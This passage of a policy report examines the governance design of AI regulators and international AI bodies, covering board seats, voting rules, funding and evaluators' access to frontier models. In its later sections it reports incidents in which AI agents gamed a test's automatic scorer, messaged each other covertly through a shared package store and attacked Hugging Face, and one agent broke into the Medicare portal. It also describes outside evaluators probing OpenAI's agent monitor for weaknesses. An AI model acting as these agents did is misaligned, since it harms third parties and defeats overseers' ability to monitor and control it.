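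Much less is public about the White House plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a 23 July analysis by three former officials and policy researchers, cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing the plan and that it was modelled on FINRA. In July, FINRA's board had more public members than industry members. If the SEC approves the November filing, an AI regulator with the same board structure would give AI companies a majority of the seats.

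According to press reports in September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning their own voluntary body. A body that companies can join or leave freely may produce good tests, but even a board with an independent majority could not make an unwilling company do anything. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, made a similar objection to voluntary schemes in general. He said the international bodies that set standards for banks and against money laundering worked because countries faced consequences for ignoring them.

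In an essay in June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with legal authority to block unsafe models. No company would have a seat on it, and if it copied the FAA strictly, it would have a single administrator rather than a board to divide between public and industry members.

Without industry seats, a developer would have to influence the agency from outside, as companies do with the rest of government. The agency might also be too close to the president. The administration that suspended Fable 5 had been in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and an administrator whom the president can replace may find it hard to resist a president with a grudge against a company. Amodei's plan also faces a political obstacle. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of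 June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning the agency that approves medicines.

The body Hassabis proposed would not remove that danger either, because the US government would keep its export control powers. A model that had passed every test could still become unavailable overnight. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called the June order "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any company that became inconvenient.

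### Who is independent of the AI companies?

Hassabis's plan depends on how "independent" is defined. NASD's experience with its public directors shows how loosely a regulator can interpret such a term when it classifies directors itself. Independence would be even harder to police in AI. A professor may depend on a developer for research money or computing power, and a former employee may own shares that would rise in value if a model came out on time. Both would qualify as independent under a rule that excluded only current employees.

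In the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which the people on the public side acquire new conflicts of interest over time and the board moves away from public priorities, even though the seat count stays the same. Nguyen was formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was formerly the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

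A rule can address some of this. Under FINRA's by-laws, a governor's term ends at once if a majority of the other governors decides that they no longer fit the seat's category. But a board cannot remove a member for hoping to get a job at a developer such as OpenAI next year. Longer terms might help, because a governor with nine years left has less reason to think about their next employer, but they might instead give governors more time to form friendships in the industry.

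A bare majority of independent members can lose a vote if one of them sides with the rest of the board. Suppose an AI board has eleven members, six of them independent, and the other five always vote to release a model. Each independent member votes to hold back a dangerous model with probability 0.9. All six must agree to block it, and the chance of that is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If eight of the eleven were independent, only six of the eight would have to agree, and the chance would rise to about 96%. The assumption about the other members is harsh, since a government representative might well vote for caution, and real members also influence each other. Even so, independent members should have much more than half the seats if their majority is to hold when a few of them vote the other way.

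Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that testing frontier models would produce findings with national security value, unlike any FINRA examination to date. Board members might therefore need security clearances. Since the government grants those, it could gain an unofficial veto over who counts as a suitable independent expert.

The paper's main concern about independence is funding. It compares a regulator that depends on AI companies' money to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and risked losing those customers if they gave low ratings. The comparison fits a voluntary body best, because a developer that disliked its results could stop paying. Once the law requires every developer to take part, a developer can leave the body only by leaving the American market.

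Still, a compulsory AI regulator would have far fewer payers than FINRA, which can lose any one of its 2,847 small firms with little effect on its budget. If five developers shared the cost of an AI body equally, a dispute with one of them would put a fifth of the budget at risk. The three authors would direct company money to shared testing equipment and keep it out of the work that defines what "safe" and "tested" mean. This division is sensible, but it would not settle who sits on the board, and someone would have to find neutral funding for the definitional work.

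### The case for letting the firms in

A serious argument for giving developers seats is that they employ most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. The science of testing is young. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, models become too capable for the standard tests, and results often come without any statement of their uncertainty. A board of outsiders might demand an impossible test, or accept a worthless one because its results were presented impressively, and a member who has trained such a model could point out these mistakes.

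The dealers who sat on NASD's committees understood quotations and spreads better than almost anyone in the country. Their expertise did not help investors, because they also profited from the practice that needed investigating.

The 1996 order allowed NASD's staff to consult representatives of member firms on technical matters, but only on the staff's own initiative. The staff could therefore use the industry's knowledge without giving it a say in individual cases. An AI body could similarly have the developers' engineers explain a test, answer questions about it and help run it, while leaving the decision to people with nothing to gain from the result. Hiring some of those engineers would be even better, if the body could match their salaries.

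Industry seats are also riskier in AI than in brokerage because there are so few frontier developers. FINRA oversees about three thousand firms, and most decisions about one of them hardly affect the rest. If Google and OpenAI both had seats on an AI board, each would vote on the other's models, and a month's delay to one company's model can greatly benefit its competitor. Making Google abstain on its own models would leave those decisions to its rivals, and making every developer abstain would exclude the industry members from the cases where their knowledge was supposed to be most useful.

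If Amazon and Anthropic had been on the same board in June, when Amazon's researchers reported the weakness in Fable 5 and Anthropic disputed its importance, the other members would have had to work out whether the disagreement was technical or commercial.

A better argument for industry seats is that they might make developers more willing to hand over their models for testing and obey the results. That could help while the scheme is voluntary, but once a model must pass before release, developers have to cooperate whether or not they have a vote.

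### If the thirty days run out

Hassabis's phrase about sharing models "up to 30 days before release" covers when developers hand over a model, but it sets no deadline for the board's answer. Read literally, it could also let a company submit a model only a week before release. This hardly matters during the voluntary stage, because the developer can release the model even if the board ties or the testers have not finished. The developer would then lose some of the prestige Hassabis talks about, and a public complaint from the testers might embarrass it.

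In the compulsory stage, a tied vote would block a model's release, as it would on a council of twelve that had to approve each release. Developers would then have much more reason to care who sat on the board, and would presumably lobby harder over each appointment than they did when the seats were new.

They would also lobby for a clause that approves a model automatically if the regulator has not responded within thirty days. Without a deadline, an understaffed regulator can hold up a harmless model for months, and NASD's slow handling of applications shows that such delays do happen. But the clause would reward a developer for submitting an unusually complicated model or answering the testers' questions slowly. It would be most dangerous with open models, because once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them.

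A compromise would be to pause the deadline while the developer owes the testers information, and to allow one extension for a stated reason. If the second deadline passed without a decision, the model could be released to a small group of vetted users, as when the council is divided, but only if the developer runs it on its own computers and can control who has access.

If the White House plan includes approval before release, FINRA offers little guidance on how to design it. FINRA mostly examines firms that are already in business, and a tied vote on its board does not by itself stop anyone from selling shares. FINRA's nearest equivalent to such approval is the admission of new member firms, which the 1996 order moved from committees of members to the staff, under uniform published standards.

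Leaving individual decisions to professional staff is probably the best part of FINRA's structure to copy. If staff decided whether each AI model had passed, a tie on the board could delay the next version of the tests or the next budget, but it could not delay or approve a release. The board would still need a way to hear appeals, where the default outcome of a tied vote would matter again. The simplest rule is that the staff's decision stands unless a majority votes to change it.

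Amodei's agency would have no tied votes, but it would still have the deadline problem. If an agency only has the power to block a model, the model can be released when the agency does nothing. The FAA, by contrast, must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. "FAA-style" therefore suggests that a model would need approval before release, while "power to block" suggests that it would not. An understaffed agency would hold models up under the first arrangement and let them through under the second. Congress would have to choose between the two in the statute, and the best-informed witnesses at the hearing would be the companies that build the models.

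## How states are represented in international AI bodies

Congress can regulate OpenAI and Anthropic by itself, but an international body needs the United States and China, the two main host states for frontier developers, either to join or to depend on states that do. By December 2026 governments had created two bodies for AI, a scientific panel at the United Nations and an intergovernmental organization in Shanghai, and started to discuss a third. China backs both existing bodies. The United States voted against the panel, and no report on the signings in Shanghai names it as a member.

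### Forty experts at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not speak for their governments (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025). The Secretary-General invites applications and proposes 40 candidates to the Assembly, balancing regions, genders and levels of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation.

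The nationality limit applies equally to every country. The United States and China can hold at most four seats between them, a tenth of the panel, whereas the Trusteeship Council gave half its seats to the states it supervised. American and Chinese researchers probably know more than anyone about how the most capable models behave, so the limit may deprive the panel of some expertise. The panel can partly compensate by consulting outsiders. In September the Secretary-General, António Guterres, encouraged experts from frontier laboratories to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

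Employees of AI companies can become members, though the resolution's limit on affiliation keeps each company to two. Employees of the UN system are excluded. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and must continue to do so if they become members.

Even with disclosure, Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, though it supported the panel. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine's delegate described this person as closely linked to Russian institutions and as a manager of a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained because the Assembly voted on the whole list at once, so it could not reject one name without rejecting the other 39.

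One of the panel's two co-chairs must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. This rule gives the two groups equal representation among the co-chairs, but it does not separate host states from other states. At the UN, China works with the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, so an equal split between developed and developing states would put one of the two main host states on each side.

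A larger council could use the same split so that neither the United States nor China has a veto. Suppose it had seven developed and seven developing members and copied the ozone committee's voting rule, which requires two thirds of the votes and a majority of each group. The United States would need three other developed countries to block a decision within its group, and China would need three other developing ones. If the council instead required a majority of host states, and only these two qualified, either could block any decision alone.

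### The American objection

The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. Of the UN's 193 members, 117 voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 did not vote.

The American delegate said she objected "with sovereignty in mind". She called the panel and a yearly dialogue that the same resolution created a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

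Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had consistently asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries fair inclusion in AI governance. She said well-governed AI could improve public services and widen access to education and health, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

One delegate opposed regulation by the UN, while the other wanted developing countries to have a say, which is a largely separate issue. The panel has little power to regulate and gives developing countries only a limited say. It may publish one summary report a year, along with thematic briefs, and the report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its mandate excludes military AI. Experts from developing countries can influence the report's content, but no government or company has to act on it.

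The United States could have made a better case that an official assessment puts pressure on governments even without legal force. The panel's brief on AI safety and the loss of human control came out in September together with the Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, and Guterres welcomed both in one statement. A government that wants no new rules has some reason to dislike that pairing. But the same complaint would apply to any persuasive scientific report, whoever published it.

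Britain's delegate raised the practical problem of how the panel's 40 experts would decide what to write. He urged them to agree on how to use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the procedure. If every member has to accept every sentence, one expert with close ties to a developer can remove a warning that the other 39 support. A majority rule would produce clearer reports, but a hostile government could quote the dissenters. The Trusteeship Council let members attach minority views to its reports, and the panel could do the same.

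The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting that the American delegate objected to, lasts up to two days and is open to governments, companies and other interested groups. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The European Union's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), described it as the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on the subject. Two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting, so there is no decision for a majority to impose on a minority.

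The next meeting, in New York in 2027, may matter more. Its co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to the panel and the dialogue. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether either of them continues. The other members could outvote the United States again, but they would still be voting only on advice and meetings, so no American company would have to change anything.

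### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries met in Shanghai to sign an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* listed Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) also named Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia.

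On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (CCTV News, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*, 2026). By 9 November, the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026).

The organization was still being set up at that point. China's legislature had approved the agreement three days earlier, and the ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) contains the legislature's one-sentence decision but not the agreement. Searches have found no public text of the agreement, though one may exist, so it is unclear what organs the organization will have or how they will vote.

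The voting rule would greatly affect whether the other members could overrule China. The table assumes that all 38 founding members vote.

| Possible rule | Votes needed to pass | Allies China would need to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20 | 18 |
| Two thirds | 26 | 12 |
| Consensus | No objection | None |
| Majorities of host states and of other states | 19 of 37 others, plus China | None |

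In the last row, China is counted as the only host state among the members, which seems right based on the published names. Giving the two groups equal seats or equal voting power would then give China as much weight as the other 37 countries together. A simple majority rule would protect those countries far better if they were willing to vote against the state that founded the organization and hosts its headquarters, but many of them may not be.

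The subjects that members will vote on also matter. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua's account of the agreement adds that the organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. In November the foreign ministry said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and on building capacity in the Global South (developing countries).

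Capacity building is useful, and a health ministry in Togo may get more from trained staff and cheap computing power than from a vote on model testing in California. But teaching a country to use AI gives it no power to examine the company that built the model, and none of the reported aims includes examining developers. If the organization never supervises anyone, its members will have no decisions on which they could overrule China.

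Two of the signatories, Togo and Tanzania, include former trust territories whose inhabitants had no vote on the Trusteeship Council. Their governments now have a seat in Shanghai. Guterres told the conference there that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A seat will matter more to them if it includes a vote on something that China would otherwise decide alone.

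The United States is unlikely to join an AI organization headquartered in China. It had already called an advisory panel in New York an overreach, and it would presumably object more to this organization. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, compares the two countries' antagonism over AI to the Cold War. They have since agreed to talk to each other about AI, but that agreement doesn't require either country to join the other's institutions.

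### The call by Finland and Norway

The September call came from governments that mostly buy frontier AI instead of building it. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed a few days after his office learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal. Other signatories came from Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

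The day after the launch, the signatories did not include Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States or China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Failing to sign doesn't always mean opposition. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency, so he may have preferred to lead his own initiative.

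Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai in July that the new organization could become a leading institution for global AI, and two months later he signed a call to explore creating another one. Countries without a frontier developer have little to lose by joining every body open to them, unless one asks its members to stop dealing with the others.

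The call is for UN members to "explore creating" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. It does not specify members or a voting rule, which makes the proposed design hard to assess. The omission probably helped the call gain signatures, because governments that disagree about seats can still agree to explore the idea.

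Standard-setting, verification and convening need different rules. States can vote on standards, and a state that loses the vote can decline to put them into its law. Verification depends on the host state's consent because inspectors have to enter a laboratory. Before a meeting can be convened, someone has to decide that a model has crossed the threshold. If the members decide, host states with enough votes can block a meeting about their own developers.

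The charter could solve that last problem fairly simply by requiring a meeting, without any vote, whenever independent evaluators report a crossing. A tie could still stop the members from agreeing on what to do, but it could not stop them from hearing the evaluators' findings. The hosts would probably resist such a clause less than they would resist binding orders, since it would oblige them only to attend and listen. They could still stay away or prevent the evaluators from testing the model.

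### What an atomic agency for AI would copy

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA guarantees advanced states places on its 35-member board without giving them half of the votes. The outgoing board designates some members, usually thirteen, from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a conference of all the IAEA's member states elects the other 22. Each board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority of those present and voting.

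If everyone votes, a motion needs 18 of the 35 votes. The 22 elected members can pass one even if all 13 advanced states oppose it, so the advanced states cannot be sure of blocking a finding they dislike. They need at least five elected members to vote with them. The budget instead requires two thirds, or 24 votes, so any 12 members can block it. The advanced states could therefore refuse to fund more inspectors by voting together.

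A similar board for AI would guarantee seats to the United States and China. They would need 16 allies to defeat an ordinary motion if they voted together, and each would need 17 if they voted separately, as they often would. The supervising side would find it much easier to reach a decision than on a council of six host states and six others, so the hosts would have less reason to join.

The most powerful states accept the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board's arrangement partly because the agency asks less of them than of others. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and lets them keep their weapons programmes outside its inspections. The most powerful states mainly supervise others on the IAEA's board, but they would be the main parties supervised by an AI board with the same seats, since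 their own laboratories train the models that worry everyone else.

The founders could copy the nuclear bargain more closely by letting states that already host frontier developers keep them and using inspections to stop new ones from appearing elsewhere. The United States and China might like that. Countries such as India and France would have good reason to refuse, and Australia would gain little because the agent in the Medicare portal came from an established American company.

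The IAEA board can act on a mere failure to verify in its dealings with Argentina and Brazil. An AI board would find this power useful even without such a bargain. It could find against a host state that refused access to a model, without first proving that the model was dangerous. Eighteen governments could make that finding over American or Chinese opposition, but if the case then went to the Security Council, as serious nuclear cases do, either country could veto any penalty.

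*Article III* of a draft treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, provides for an agency with three organs: a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. The article is part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The conference sets overall policy, adopts the budget and elects the council. It can change the treaty's annexes only on the council's recommendation, and it considers compliance matters that the council reports.

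A host state would therefore care most about the council. Suppose 100 countries join and elect a council of 15 that decides by majority. Eight governments could keep a new annex from reaching the conference, even if the other 92 wanted it. Whether the United States and China could assemble those eight would depend on who had elected the council. The conference, however, can replace council members who keep blocking what most parties want. Reserving seats for host states would weaken that power, but without reserved seats the hosts might not ratify the treaty.

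### A standards body with a blacklist

Robert Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes in *Foreign Affairs* that the two main host states will not soon accept a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. He proposes a body that sets safety standards, certifies the countries whose laws meet them and names those whose laws do not. Members would trade AI technology only with countries that qualify.

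His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration, and it has grown from 16 members to 40. It examines whether governments regulate their banks properly, but does not inspect banks itself. It puts governments that fall short on a grey list or a black list. Banks then often stop doing business in blacklisted countries, because a mistake there could lead to billions in fines or the loss of access to dollar payments. About 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

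An AI version could also start with a summit declaration, which Trager thinks would take only months. Members might agree to ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside safety evaluations, and allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision. Each member would write the standards into its own law. The body could read American statutes and executive orders to find out whether the United States requires companies to report incidents.

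Reviewing a law does not show whether companies obey it. A reporting duty would have helped Australia only after OpenAI noticed the Medicare intrusion, which took weeks. Trager proposes monitoring compliance through data from cloud computing providers and agreements under which developers share information directly. Those providers are largely American too, so much of the evidence would again depend on US cooperation.

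He expects Washington and Beijing to join, particularly if their trading partners do. The reasoning is easy to put in numbers. Let *c* be what it costs a host state to meet the standards and *L* what it would lose if every other country refused to trade AI technology with it. If the members account for a share *s* of that loss, staying outside costs *sL*. Joining is cheaper when

*s* > *c*/*L*.

If compliance costs 30 and complete isolation costs 100, a host state should join once the members account for more than 30% of the relevant trade. A supplier that is hard to replace counts for more than its share of sales. Trager mentions Dutch chipmaking machines, German optics, South Korean memory, and materials from Japan and Taiwan. Of these five suppliers, only the Netherlands and Germany signed the September call at its launch.

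The threat is weak because the suppliers might not carry it out. If the Dutch government stopped exports to the United States, it would hurt one of the country's most valuable companies and invite retaliation from an ally it relies on for defence. Most of these countries would find it easier to cut off China. But a standards body that was strict with China and lenient with the United States would give the Chinese government a strong argument for staying in Shanghai.

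The power of other members to overrule a host state would depend on who decides which countries belong on the list. If every member had to agree, the United States could veto its own listing. If the country under review had no vote but everyone else had to agree, a single ally could block the listing. With 40 members and a simple majority, 21 governments could list the United States over its objections. Of these rules, majority voting would give the body the most power over the United States, but it would also give the United States the strongest reason not to join.

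Still, leaving Trager's organization would have more serious consequences than Britain and the United States faced when they left the UN's Committee of 24. That committee could only criticize them, while members of Trager's organization could go on refusing to sell chips to a country after it had left. His proposal comes closest to giving outvoted host states something to lose by leaving, though it relies more on trade than on seats to do this.

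The same pressure could fall on the wrong countries. A poor country without an AI regulator may fail the standards because it has nobody to write the rules, even though it has no frontier developer and endangers no one. It could lose access to cloud computing while a rich host state with capable lawyers passes. The September call was for governments to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI, and a list that covered only countries hosting frontier developers or large data centres would fit that aim better. Such a list would also be an open attempt by all other countries to discipline a few powerful states, which might prefer that it include some poorer countries that fail the standards.

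### A network without seats

Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, supports the September call's demand for testing and independent evaluation but doubts that a new central institution is the right way to provide them. Leaders from more than 30 countries had signed the call by mid-October, when he wrote. He worries that governments lack the technical ability to test frontier models and so rely on developers for the evidence they need to regulate them. A council of ministers would have the same problem however it divided its seats.

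On the internet, for example, one organization develops technical standards, regional registries coordinate blocks of addresses, and another organization coordinates domain names and other identifiers. None of them runs the whole network. After the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the internet in 1988, a coordination centre opened in the United States, but it did not become a global security authority. Response teams formed in different countries and industries, and from 1990 they exchanged information through a forum.

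Konstantinos Komaitis wants many national and regional institutes that can test models, investigate incidents and challenge companies' claims. They would use common methods, so that a test in London could be compared with one in Nairobi. Institutes accredited as able to handle frontier systems safely would get controlled access to models. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a failure in a local language or a public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

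He writes that the aim is to keep any one actor from controlling the knowledge, not "to give every actor an equal seat at the table." This directly challenges the idea that fair representation means more seats, and the published findings of the League's experts and the missions to the trust territories somewhat support his view.

Such a network takes no votes, so its members could not overrule a host state. Host states would also have little reason to stay out, at least at first. Their own institutes would gain from other countries' tests and incident reports, and the states could leave without breaking a treaty. Willing countries could start the network and add China or the United States later.

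The comparison with the internet is weaker where interests diverge. Network operators adopt common standards because they want their networks to connect, and security teams share warnings because any of them could be attacked next. A developer that expects a bad test result gains nothing by making the test possible. Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet and that his institutes would need access to models, which a few companies control.

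Access is less of a problem for open models, since an institute can download the weights and run its own tests. For an unreleased model, the developer or its host state has to give evaluators access. Twelve institutes that disagree with OpenAI can each publish a report without waiting for a majority, but the reports will contain little if none of the institutes has had access to the model.

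## Access, money and publicity: what seats do not settle

Suppose an international council had met at the end of August 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, to vote on whether the company's safeguards were adequate. Members could have read two reports on the attack, both published on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, and outside investigators wrote the other under an agreement with OpenAI that ruled out any assessment of its safeguards. However the council divided its seats, every member would have had to rely on the company's account of those safeguards.

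Members without their own evidence can still vote against the supervised party, but only on suspicion, and the other side can fairly point that out. The Trusteeship Council at least had visiting missions, though each needed the administering state's agreement. In 2026 most outside knowledge of frontier developers also depended on the developers' consent.

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on it, each meant to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. While looking for a way to cheat, they discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's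 automatic scorer worked.

These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI admitted three investigators for a total of six days, after first planning on two. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, why they did it and whether they tried to hide it. They left out how far the attackers got into anyone's systems, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes would work.

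On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of what agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI provided a much fuller set. To check it, they picked 100 messages at random from the message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check was sensible, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts. The investigators could not search the company's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too.

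OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators said that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were affected by concern that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. An inspector with a legal right to return would not have to consider whether a report might discourage future invitations.

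OpenAI's own report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI's contained some of the most damaging facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* highlighted three: an internal team had seen models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, and training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated the key findings, but a company's advisers don't usually decide what it publishes, and METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report beforehand. If OpenAI had left out the warning in May, a council would probably not have known to ask about it.

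### Desks at Anthropic

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories and publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days. On 5 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people who said that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve whole reports.

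Ten days later Anthropic announced an agreement that went beyond those demands. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, but may not reveal the redacted text.

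This is much better than OpenAI's terms in August. Evaluators who are already in the building when something goes wrong know whom to ask, and they may notice a warning like the one in May before any attack. But METR is the only organization with this level of access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review, but evaluators who hope to move up a tier have a reason to be agreeable.

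Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Both arrangements place outsiders inside the company, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them.

Less is public about OpenAI's side of the pledge. METR announced on 22 October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and had found several new weaknesses. This work was useful, but it was a short project rather than a standing presence.

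### Access by law

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose models in Europe, and it can evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion.

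The value of a right of access depends on how much access it actually provides. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's AI code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. They also note that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time.

A simple example shows why this matters to someone casting a vote. Suppose one model in five is dangerous. An evaluator with good access detects the danger in 90% of dangerous models, an evaluator with poor access detects it in 30%, and neither raises false alarms. If the first evaluator finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous anyway is

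0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4%.

If the second finds nothing, it is

0.2 × 0.7 / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) = 14.9%.

Both evaluators would report that they had found no danger. A council member could tell the two results apart only if the reports also described the access each evaluator had. In October, METR asked developers to allow such descriptions, among other things.

The Next Web also noted that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

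Illinois's SB 315 will require independent annual audits from 2028. An audit could establish whether a developer has a working procedure for alerts like the one OpenAI received in June, but it would be too slow to catch an attack that lasted a few days. Much will also depend on the auditors' incentives, because an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year has some of the worries METR described.

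The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September, is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but Reuters noted that the one-page document did not say how to conduct the reviews.

| Arrangement | Who grants access | Who pays | Are findings published? | What follows a refusal |
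|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August 2026 | OpenAI | METR took no fee; OpenAI gave free use of its models | Yes, after OpenAI's redactions | Bad publicity |
| METR staff at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Anthropic | METR takes no company money; Anthropic provides offices and equipment | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Bad publicity and a broken promise |
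| European Commission, with powers to fine from August 2026 | The law | The public | Not automatically | A fine, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The developer | Not specified | Not specified | No legal penalty |

No arrangement in the table combines a legal right of access with a firm commitment to publish. METR can tell the public a great deal about Anthropic, but only while Anthropic allows it access. The Commission can require answers, but it must protect trade secrets and need not publish what it learns.

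### Money and skill

METR avoids the main objection to industry funding, because it has not accepted money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over six months. Philanthropists can lose interest, but METR does not depend on a company such as OpenAI to pay its staff.

METR accepts free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 over six days in the Hugging Face investigation. At that pace a full year would cost about $24 million, a third of the new commitments, so METR could pay for an occasional investigation itself. But the investigators also needed OpenAI's permission to use a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the filters that block requests about hacking. They called this access crucial, and METR could not have bought it. A public body with a generous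 budget would still need a legal right to the same access.

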